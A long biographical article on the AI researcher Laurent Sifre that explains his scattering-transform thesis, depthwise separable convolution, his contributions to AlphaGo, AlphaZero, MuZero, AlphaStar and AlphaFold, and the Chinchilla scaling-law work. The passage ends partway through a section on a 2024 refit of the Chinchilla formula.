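# Laurent Sifre: a professional biography, from École Polytechnique to DeepMind and H Company

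## Who is Laurent Sifre, and what did he work on for his doctorate?

Laurent Sifre is a French applied mathematician and artificial-intelligence researcher. In 2013 he was an intern at Google Brain, which was one of Google's AI research groups at the time. He defended his doctoral thesis on 6 October 2014 at École Polytechnique, an engineering school outside Paris. He then spent about nine years at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, where he worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo (2016) and the language model Chinchilla (2022). After DeepMind, he co-founded H Company, a Paris startup, and was its chief technology officer until at least January 2026.

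His thesis was about image classification, the task of labelling new pictures correctly after learning from labelled examples. By 2014 the best programs for this were neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple calculations. It learns its numerical settings, called parameters, from examples, and the number of parameters is the usual measure of its size. Networks for images rely on convolution, in which the program slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer applies many filters, producing a stack of maps called channels. Researchers compare programs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The best-known benchmark for images was ImageNet, whose 2012 edition had 1.2 million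 training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The problem

A picture of tree bark still shows bark if the camera moves sideways, turns, or catches the trunk where it curves, but the pixel values change greatly. In *Rigid-Motion Scattering For Image Classification*, Sifre (2014) looked for an image description that stays the same under such changes in view and still distinguishes different classes. His supervisor was Stéphane Mallat, a mathematician who works on wavelets (the small wave-shaped filters described below).

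Ignoring shifts alone is easy. The Fourier transform breaks an image into regular waves, and the strengths of those waves stay the same when the image moves. But stretch the image very slightly and the fine waves change frequency so much that the two descriptions no longer match. The thesis therefore asks for stability as well. If $x$ is the image and $x_\tau$ is the same image with each point $u$ displaced by $\tau(u)$, the description $\Phi$ should satisfy

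$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_\tau)\| \le C\,\|\nabla\tau\|_\infty\,\|x\|$$

for some constant $C$. The term $\nabla\tau$ measures how unevenly the points move. For a pure shift it is zero, so the description cannot change at all; for a slight bend it is small, so the description can change only slightly. Ignoring every deformation would go too far: as Sifre and Mallat (2014), in *Rigid-Motion Scattering for Texture Classification*, point out, enough bending turns a handwritten 1 into a 7.

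A neural network can learn this invariance from enough data. Sifre instead fixed the filters mathematically in advance, so that the invariance could be proved and required no training examples.

### The scattering transform

Sifre used the scattering transform, which Mallat had introduced and Bruna and Mallat (2012) had applied to handwritten digits and textures in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*. The transform begins by filtering the image with wavelets. He used Morlet wavelets, which are sine waves that fade out under a bell-shaped curve, so each one responds to ripples of one width and direction near one point. In several experiments he rotated the wavelet to eight angles and stretched it to five sizes, each double the last, giving 40 filters that each produce one map.

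The next operation is the modulus, or absolute value. A Morlet wavelet's output is a complex number with a size and a phase. The phase depends on where the crests fall, so even the smallest shift changes it. The modulus drops the phase and keeps the size, which measures the strength of the ripple. Without the modulus, the positive and negative swings would cancel in the averaging that follows, leaving almost nothing.

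Averaging over a smooth window $\phi_J$, about $2^J$ pixels wide, then makes the numbers nearly indifferent to shifts smaller than the window. This yields the first-order coefficients

$$S_1x(u,\theta,j) = |x \star \psi_{\theta,j}| \star \phi_J(u),$$

where $\psi_{\theta,j}$ is the wavelet at angle $\theta$ and scale $2^j$, and $\star$ stands for convolution. They resemble SIFT, a hand-designed image descriptor in wide use at the time.

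Averaging has a price, because it wipes out how the ripples vary from place to place. Scattering recovers part of that by repetition. It takes each map as it was before averaging, filters it with a second set of wavelets, takes the modulus again and only then averages:

$$S_2x(u,\lambda_1,\lambda_2) = \big||x \star \psi_{\lambda_1}| \star \psi_{\lambda_2}\big| \star \phi_J(u), \qquad \lambda=(\theta,j).$$

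A first-order coefficient might measure how much fine vertical striping a fabric has, and a second-order one would then measure whether the striping comes in patches, and how large and regular they are. Higher orders are possible, but the first two hold most of the signal's energy, and the second wavelet only needs to be coarser than the first. With eight angles and five scales, there are 40 first-order and 640 second-order coefficients. Sifre and Mallat also show that two descriptions are never further apart than the two images were, so a little noise in an image cannot cause a large difference in its description. The layout is that of a convolutional network, but only the final classifier is learned.

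### Position and rotation together

Bruna and Mallat's version handles only shifts. When the image rotates, coefficients for one angle move to another. Sifre and Mallat used this regularity in a 2012 conference paper. They first applied the ordinary scattering, which removes position, and then a second scattering along the angle, which removes rotation. They later called this separable scattering because it handles the two variables one after the other.

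The separable method is simple, but it ignores too much. Sifre first illustrates this with shifts alone. If a program removes horizontal shifts from each row of an image separately and then removes vertical shifts, it gives the same result for the original and for a scrambled copy in which every row has slid by a different amount. The same problem arises with position and angle. Suppose a texture has patches of vertical ripples and patches of horizontal ripples at the same points of a grid, and only the horizontal ripples move by half a grid step. The texture now looks different, but its description stays the same because the separable method averages the vertical and horizontal maps independently, and neither average changes.

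Sifre's main contribution, which he and Mallat first published in 2013, was to avoid that early averaging. After the first layer, he treats the maps as one function $\tilde x(v,\theta)$ of position and angle and filters it in both at once. The filters live on the group of rigid motions, that is, all combinations of a shift and a rotation. The order of a shift and a rotation matters, so the spatial filter $y$ has to turn along with the angle:

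$$\tilde x\,\tilde\star\,\tilde y(v,\theta)=\int_0^{2\pi}\!\Big(\int_{\mathbb{R}^2}\tilde x(v',\theta')\,y\big(r_{-\theta'}(v-v')\big)\,dv'\Big)\,\bar y(\theta-\theta')\,d\theta'.$$

Here $r_{-\theta'}$ is a rotation by $-\theta'$. The inner integral filters each angle's map in the plane, and the outer one combines the maps across angles with the filter $\bar y$. This splits the work into two steps that need little computation. The averaging comes only afterwards, so the method keeps the link between where a ripple is and which way it points.

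### Results on textures and objects

Sifre tested separable scattering on Outex10, a benchmark of 24 textures. The 20 training images per class all have the same orientation and the test images are rotated by up to 90 degrees, so a program cannot learn rotation from the examples. Sifre's method mislabelled 1.25% of the test images, against 1.74% for the best rival method, a descriptor based on local Fourier phases. The benchmark is easy, and Sifre calls it closer to matching than to true classification. In a more telling second experiment, he distorted every test image horizontally by a factor of 1.3, but not the training images. The stability condition kept his method's error to 6.9%, while the error rose to 22.0% for the Fourier-phase method and 32.5% for another method, which builds histograms of small pixel patterns.

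For harder textures he used the joint version. The classifier fits a flat subspace to the logarithms of each class's scattering coefficients, including those of enlarged or reduced copies of the training images. It then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest subspace. The error rates below are percentages calculated from the mean accuracies that Sifre and Mallat report over 200 random splits of the data.

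| Benchmark (training images per class) | Shift-only scattering | Joint scattering | Joint, with logarithm and scale handling | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH-TIPS (5) | 30.9 | 30.5 | 15.7 | 19.8 (log-Gaussian Cox processes) |
| KTH-TIPS (40) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 (Sorted Random Projections) |
| UIUCTex (5) | 50.0 | 22.9 | 6.7 | 6.6 (Wavelet Multifractal Spectrum) |
| UIUCTex (20) | 20.2 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 (Basic Image Features) |
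| UMDTex (5) | 19.8 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 6.6 (Wavelet Multifractal Spectrum) |
| UMDTex (20) | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 (Sorted Random Projections) |

Joint filtering makes almost no difference on KTH-TIPS, which contains no rotations, but it cuts the error from 20.2% to 3.3% on UIUCTex, where surfaces rotate and bend freely. This pattern fits the theory well. The lead over earlier methods is smaller, and several of the final margins are no larger than the spread between random splits. The comparison also omits separable scattering, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain comes from joint filtering and how much from handling rotation at all.

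Joint scattering did much worse on a fourth benchmark, FMD, which contains Flickr photographs of ten materials. Photographs of the same material may show different kinds of objects. With 50 training images per class, joint scattering classified 53.3% of images correctly (the running text of both works gives 52.2%). Among earlier methods, Sorted Random Projections had reached 48.2% and SIFT alone 41.2%, but a system that combined many descriptors had reached 60.6%.

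Everyday objects such as cars and chairs needed a different design because they usually stand upright, which makes their orientation a useful clue. Edouard Oyallon, a colleague in Mallat's group at the École normale supérieure in Paris, led this work. *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre, 2013) introduced a two-layer version that keeps information about rotation. Sifre's thesis compares such a version with the first layers of a network trained on ImageNet. On Caltech-101, with 30 training images per class, two fixed layers reached 68.8% accuracy and two learned layers 66.2%. On Caltech-256, with 60 per class, the fixed layers reached 34.6% and the learned ones 39.6%. Sifre concluded that the early layers of a network capture basic geometry and may not need training. The Caltech-101 result supports this conclusion better than the Caltech-256 result, and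 the full seven-layer network was far more accurate on both, at 85.5% and 72.6% respectively.

### Fixed filters after the thesis

Later work did not close that gap. Two months after the defence, *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (Oyallon and Mallat, 2014) presented an improved version that raised the Caltech-256 score to 43.6%, compared with 70.6% for a learned network. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour images, the improved version scored 82.3% and a learned network 91.8%. The method matched those that learn from unlabelled images, but Oyallon and Mallat acknowledged that networks trained with labels captured geometric properties that scattering missed.

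Researchers then combined fixed and learned layers. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) reports 68.7% accuracy on ImageNet for a scattering stage followed by a ten-layer network. An ordinary 18-layer network of similar size reached 68.9%, so the fixed stage barely reduced accuracy, but a 200-layer network reached 78.3%. The hybrids did better than comparable learned networks when training data was scarce, which is where built-in geometry ought to help most. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), scattering plus a single learned dictionary of patterns beat AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. According to the same paper, no predefined description comes close to a deep learned network on ImageNet.

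Researchers have since continued to use scattering as a first stage in neural networks and to study its theory. *Beyond classification* (2026), a work on astronomical mergers, places a fixed two-order scattering network in front of learned layers to give them a simpler input. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a trainable network that starts from the wavelet filters instead of random values, much as Oyallon and colleagues had suggested in 2013. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) examines how well such networks can tell classes apart in principle, and finds that poor designs exist but good ones are easy to construct.

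### Depthwise separable convolution

The idea from the thesis that mainstream networks adopted came from Sifre's internship at Google, where he worked with DistBelief, the company's system for training large networks across many machines. He noticed that the filters learned in a network's early layers were quite redundant, since those feeding the same output channel looked much alike across input channels. An ordinary convolution learns a separate filter for every pair of input and output channels. Sifre replaced it with the two steps of his rigid-motion convolution, but with learned weights. The first step filters each input channel separately, and the second mixes the channels at each position. This method, now called depthwise separable convolution, does no averaging between the two steps, unlike separable scattering.

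The saving is easy to work out. Take filters of 3×3 pixels, 256 input channels and 256 output channels. At each position the ordinary form needs

$$3 \times 3 \times 256 \times 256 = 589{,}824$$

multiplications. The separable form, with one filter per input channel, needs

$$3 \times 3 \times 256 + 256 \times 256 = 2{,}304 + 65{,}536 = 67{,}840,$$

or about 8.7 times fewer. Nearly all of what remains is the mixing. Sifre's own layers were more generous and gave each input channel four or eight filters. In the second layer of his test network this still cut the parameters from about 614,000 to 108,000 or 216,000.

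He trained the network on ImageNet with its first two layers in the new form. It needed 20% fewer training steps, each step took less time, and the final accuracy was the same or slightly better. The thesis describes these as early experiments and gives no accuracy figures, so it is weak evidence on its own.

François Chollet built a whole image network around the operation in *Xception* (2016) and credits Sifre with developing it at Google Brain in 2013. (Chollet says that Sifre tried it in AlexNet, but the thesis names a network by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, which was a revision of AlexNet.) In *MobileNets* (2017), Howard, Zhu and colleagues used the operation to design networks small enough for phones, and they too cite the thesis as its origin. They also ran the comparison that the thesis lacks, training the same network in both forms on ImageNet. The ordinary version was right 71.7%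 of the time, with 29.3 million parameters and 4.9 billion multiply-and-add operations per image. The separable version was right 70.6% of the time, with 4.2 million parameters and 569 million operations. Sifre had reported "same or slightly better" results, but at this scale the separable version was about one percentage point less accurate, though roughly one-seventh the size.

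## What was his part in AlphaGo and the projects that followed it?

Sifre joined DeepMind as a research scientist in 2014, according to *Laurent Sifre*, his speaker biography for Slush, a technology conference in Helsinki. Before he turned to language models, he was an author on six of the laboratory's best-known projects: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, MuZero, AlphaStar and the first AlphaFold. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning group, and Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, were also authors on all six.

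In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward when they succeed, and adjusts its parameters to increase that reward. In a board game, the reward can be for winning. The program can practice through self-play, playing against copies of itself for as many games as computing time allows.

### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Chess programs had beaten world champions by searching through huge numbers of possible sequences of moves and scoring the resulting positions with hand-written rules. Go was much harder to search because a player has about 250 legal moves per turn in a game of about 150 turns, compared with about 35 moves per turn and 80 turns in chess. Nobody had found good rules for scoring Go positions either.

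In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used neural networks for both problems. A policy network suggests promising moves, so the search can ignore most of the others. A value network estimates who will win, so the search can stop before the end of the game.

The team first trained the policy network, a 13-layer convolutional network that treated the board as a small image, to imitate people. They used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an online Go server, holding back a million positions for testing. The best version predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system, but it took 55 milliseconds per position, which was too slow to be useful in play. The network used in matches was right 55.4% of the time and took 5 milliseconds. When the team put the slower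 network into the full program, it won only 5% of games against the version with the faster one.

Next, a copy of the policy network improved by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. If $p_\rho(a|s)$ is the probability that the network with parameters $\rho$ gives to move $a$ in position $s$, each move led to the adjustment

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t|s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t,$$

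where $z_t$ is +1 if the player who made the move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Moves from won games became more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After a day and 1.28 million games, the new network beat the imitation network more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead at all.

The value network came third, and the first attempt failed. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so a network trained on the human games memorised those games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated over 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

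During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in many simulated games. At each position in the tree, a simulation picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is the probability from the policy network, and $N$ is the number of earlier visits. The search therefore starts with moves that a strong player might make, and the bonus $u$ shrinks as it revisits them. On reaching a new position $s_L$, the program evaluates it in two ways and mixes the answers:

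$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda z_L.$$

The first term is the value network's estimate. The second is the result of a rollout, a fast game played to the end by a much simpler policy. The match version weighted them equally, with $\lambda = 0.5$. The program then updates the averages along the path and, when time runs out, plays the move it has visited most. The team took $P$ from the imitation network because it worked better in the search than the stronger self-play network. They suggest this is because people choose a wider range of good moves, while self-play concentrates on the single best one.

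AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. The team also removed parts of AlphaGo and rated each version on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. The best rival program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program on one machine | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
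| With simple pattern-matching in place of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |
| Search with neither network | 1,457 |

AlphaGo's search and its policy network were each weaker on their own than the Go program Crazy Stone. AlphaGo's lead came from combining the search with the neural networks.

In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, played Fan Hui, the European champion. It won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of their five informal games, which were faster. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. According to Scientific American, that version used 48 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips.

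The author-contributions statement in the 2016 paper lists Sifre ("L.S.") among twelve people who "designed and trained the neural networks in AlphaGo", but not among those who built the search or the testing framework, managed the project or wrote the paper. It does not divide the network work among the twelve, so his individual share is unclear. Silver and Aja Huang were the joint lead authors, and Sifre was fifth of twenty. Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the search and the testing framework, became one of his most frequent co-authors.

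The work suited Sifre's background. AlphaGo's networks were convolutional, like those he had studied for his thesis, and the team trained the policy network with DistBelief, which he had used as an intern. But AlphaGo handled rotation differently from his thesis. It used ordinary learned filters rather than filters that ignore rotation, even though a Go position is equally good for a player if the board is turned or flipped. Silver and colleagues note that filters that ignore rotation can help small networks but hurt large ones, because they stop the inner layers from picking out particular asymmetric patterns. The team trained AlphaGo's filters on all eight rotations and reflections of each position, and during play the program turned or flipped the board at random before each evaluation.

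### AlphaGo Zero

*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the next version, which began with random moves and learned only by self-play, without human games. A single network replaced the separate ones that had suggested moves and predicted the winner. The new program used no rollouts, and its only input was the stones on the board, whereas AlphaGo had also received some hand-designed features. The network played games using the search and learned from them, which improved the next round of games.

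After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. AlphaGo had started with the help of human examples, but Go programs evidently did not need them. Silver and Hassabis name 17 people who did the work, including Sifre, Schrittwieser, Karen Simonyan and Fan Hui, but do not say what each person did.

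### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. They trained a separate copy for each game, with the same design and almost the same settings. The network outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an expected result $v$, and training reduces the loss

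$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term is small when $v$ is close to the actual result $z$. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities produced by the look-ahead search, so the network learns to choose good moves with less searching. The third discourages very large parameters. To make the method general, the team allowed for draws and stopped using the rotations and reflections, which do not work in chess because pawns only move forward.

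In the first chess match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a champion chess program, with one minute per move. The team ran a larger test for the journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). With three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, though this was an early version of AlphaGo Zero with less than a quarter of its eventual training. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, still treats AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a game program could be both general and strong.

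Sifre is credited with a smaller part here than in AlphaGo. The journal version lists Silver, Schrittwieser, Thomas Hubert and Ioannis Antonoglou as designers of the algorithm, "with advice from" seven others, including Sifre and Simonyan. It does not list him among those who wrote the program or ran the experiments.

### MuZero

AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game to work out what position would follow a move. Few problems outside games come with such rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, had their program, MuZero, learn a substitute with three functions:

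$$s^0 = h(o_1,\ldots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1},a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k).$$

The function $h$ turns what the program has observed, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers $s^0$. For each imagined action $a^k$, $g$ predicts the immediate reward and the next list. From that list, $f$ predicts good moves and the eventual result. The lists only have to lead to accurate predictions of rewards, moves and results, and do not have to describe the real board or screen. The search uses the lists and predictions in place of the rules.

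MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Over 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program, R2D2. Planning during play helped much less in Atari than in Go, and scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate for Atari games. Sifre was fifth of twelve authors. The author list marks Schrittwieser, Antonoglou, Hubert and Silver as equal contributors and gives no separate role for Sifre.

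### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. They see only part of the map, and a program has roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. Ordinary self-play can also cycle between strategies, because one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore started by imitating human games and then trained a league of programs. The main players faced current and past opponents, while other programs, called exploiters, specialised in finding weaknesses. Training took 44 days and created almost 900 players.

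AlphaStar then played under anonymous accounts on the game's public server, with limits on its speed and its view of the map. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Training by imitation alone had already put it above 84% of players. The team announced the result on 30 October 2019 in DeepMind's *AlphaStar*. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that, because opponents did not know whom they were facing, the test could not show whether people would learn to beat AlphaStar with practice.

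Sifre was one of 20 equal contributors to the AlphaStar paper, along with Silver and Huang. Its contributions statement lists him as helping to design and build AlphaStar and to write the paper, but does not specify which component he worked on.

### The first AlphaFold

Sifre moved from games to biology with AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring this shape in a laboratory is slow and difficult. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes how AlphaFold predicted it from the sequence of amino acids.

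Their program first compared the protein's sequence with related ones. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across related proteins, they are probably close together in the folded shape. A convolutional network, similar to those used for image recognition, used these patterns to predict the probability of each range of distances between each pair of amino acids. The program combined the predictions into a score that was lower for more probable shapes, then adjusted the angles along the chain step by step to lower the score. Without the distance predictions, the average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from about 0.64 to 0.266.

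DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP13, a 2018 contest in which groups predict protein shapes that the organisers have kept secret. AlphaFold produced accurate overall shapes for 24 of the 43 protein sections that had no known close relative to copy from, while the next best method did so for 14. Its predictions for these sections still rarely approached the accuracy of laboratory measurements.

Sifre was one of five authors marked as contributing equally, with Andrew Senior, Richard Evans, John Jumper and James Kirkpatrick. He was listed much more prominently than on the AlphaZero or MuZero papers. Silver and Simonyan were also authors.

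AlphaFold 2, the more accurate system that followed, was a separate project. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) does not list Sifre as an author, although it does list Senior, Evans and Jumper. Slush's biography and H Company's profile on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle both list "AlphaFold" among his projects without giving a version. The author lists support that credit only for the 2018 system.

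## What did Gopher, RETRO and Chinchilla show, and what was his part?

By 2021 Sifre was working on language models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. DeepMind published papers on two of them, Gopher and RETRO, in December 2021 and on a third, Chinchilla, in March 2022. Sifre was an author of all three. Chinchilla had the most influence because it changed how developers divided computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text.

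### Tokens, loss and training compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens more probable.

The loss measures how far off the predictions are. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position $i$, the loss over $n$ tokens is

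$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-four chance has a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is never fully predictable.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens, it is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

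For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

### Gopher and RETRO

Jack Rae, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues described Gopher in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Developers at the time were making their models larger without training them on much more text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens as Gopher, while Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Size did seem to help, as Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

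RETRO instead looked up text while it wrote. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, gave it a database of 2 trillion tokens. RETRO divides its text into short chunks and uses a fixed network called BERT to find passages in the database that resemble the preceding chunk. Another network reads those passages, and the main model uses its output when predicting the next tokens.

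On the Pile, a large and varied collection of test text, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 despite having 25 times fewer parameters. The parameter count leaves out the database, which the program has to store and search. Still, the result suggested that a smaller model could make up for its size with access to more text, and the Chinchilla paper cites RETRO as a sign that data mattered more than researchers had thought.

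### The question behind Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so for a fixed $C$, doubling the model's size halves the text it can train on.

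Researchers already had an answer from 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law for language models. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) defines such a law as a predictable fall in loss as model size, data and compute grow, which appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kaplan's group recommended spending most new compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

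To check this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best model size and amount of training data.

The researchers trained each size of model four times, with training lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and tracked the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss.

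The Chinchilla team chose nine fixed compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to the losses for each budget and took its lowest point as the best model size.

**A fitted formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

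$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Here $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, the next term is the cost of having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the cost of limited training. Minimising the formula for a fixed $C = 6ND$ gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{a}, \quad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{b}, \qquad a=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \quad b=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

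If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The other two methods estimate $a$ and $b$ directly.

| Method | Model size ($a$) | Data ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan's group, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With both exponents at 0.5, four times the compute should be used to train a model twice as large on twice as much text. Tests with fixed compute budgets on two other datasets, one of web text and one of code, gave similar exponents.

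Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with the 2020 work to the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. Developers lower the rate gradually during training, and the final loss is lowest when the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. Those losses were higher than a properly scheduled short run would have given, so smaller amounts of training looked less effective than they were. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best size grows more slowly at larger scales. In a direct test with $10^{21}$ operations, Hoffmann's group trained a model of about the size that each analysis recommended. The 2.80-billion-parameter model based on their own analysis finished with a lower loss than the 4.74-billion-parameter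 model based on Kaplan's.

The usual rule of thumb from this work, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it, is 20 training tokens per parameter, or $D = 20N$. Suppose a developer can afford $10^{24}$ operations. Then

$$10^{24} = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2, \qquad N = \sqrt{\frac{10^{24}}{120}} \approx 9.1 \times 10^{10}.$$

The model should have about 91 billion parameters and train on about 1.8 trillion tokens. Gopher had about one token per parameter.

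### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods gave a best model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's training compute. The team chose 70 billion and trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the table, a "shot" is a worked example given to the model before the question.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
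| Training compute | about $6 \times 10^{23}$ | about the same |
| MMLU (exam questions, 5-shot) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension, few-shot) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| TriviaQA (unfiltered, 5-shot) | 63.6% | 73.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, 0-shot) | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning, 0-shot) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

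Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics, formal logic and econometrics. Its average score also beat the 63.4% that professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, it needed much less memory and computing power to run.

The formula suggests that Chinchilla's gain over Gopher came from more training data. With the published constants, Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds about 0.25. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the first figure to about 0.08, but its additional data lowers the second to about 0.16.

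Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size and amount of training text. It also used a better method for updating its parameters, a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and a different mix of sources. In a small test, the new update method and more precise storage of the parameters lowered the loss on their own. Because Chinchilla was trained on more text, its training data was also more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on its scores for predicting text than on MMLU and BIG-bench. They also acknowledged that they had only two comparable large training runs. Even so, a lead of 7 to 14 points on so many benchmarks is hard to explain by these differences alone.

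### The 2024 correction

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the fitted formula was wrong. Its four researchers, from the group Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the Chinchilla paper's charts. They dropped five runs with extremely little data per parameter and fitted the same equation to the other 240. Their constants were $\alpha = 0.3478$, $\beta = 0.3658$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2{,}085.43$ and $E = 1.8172$.

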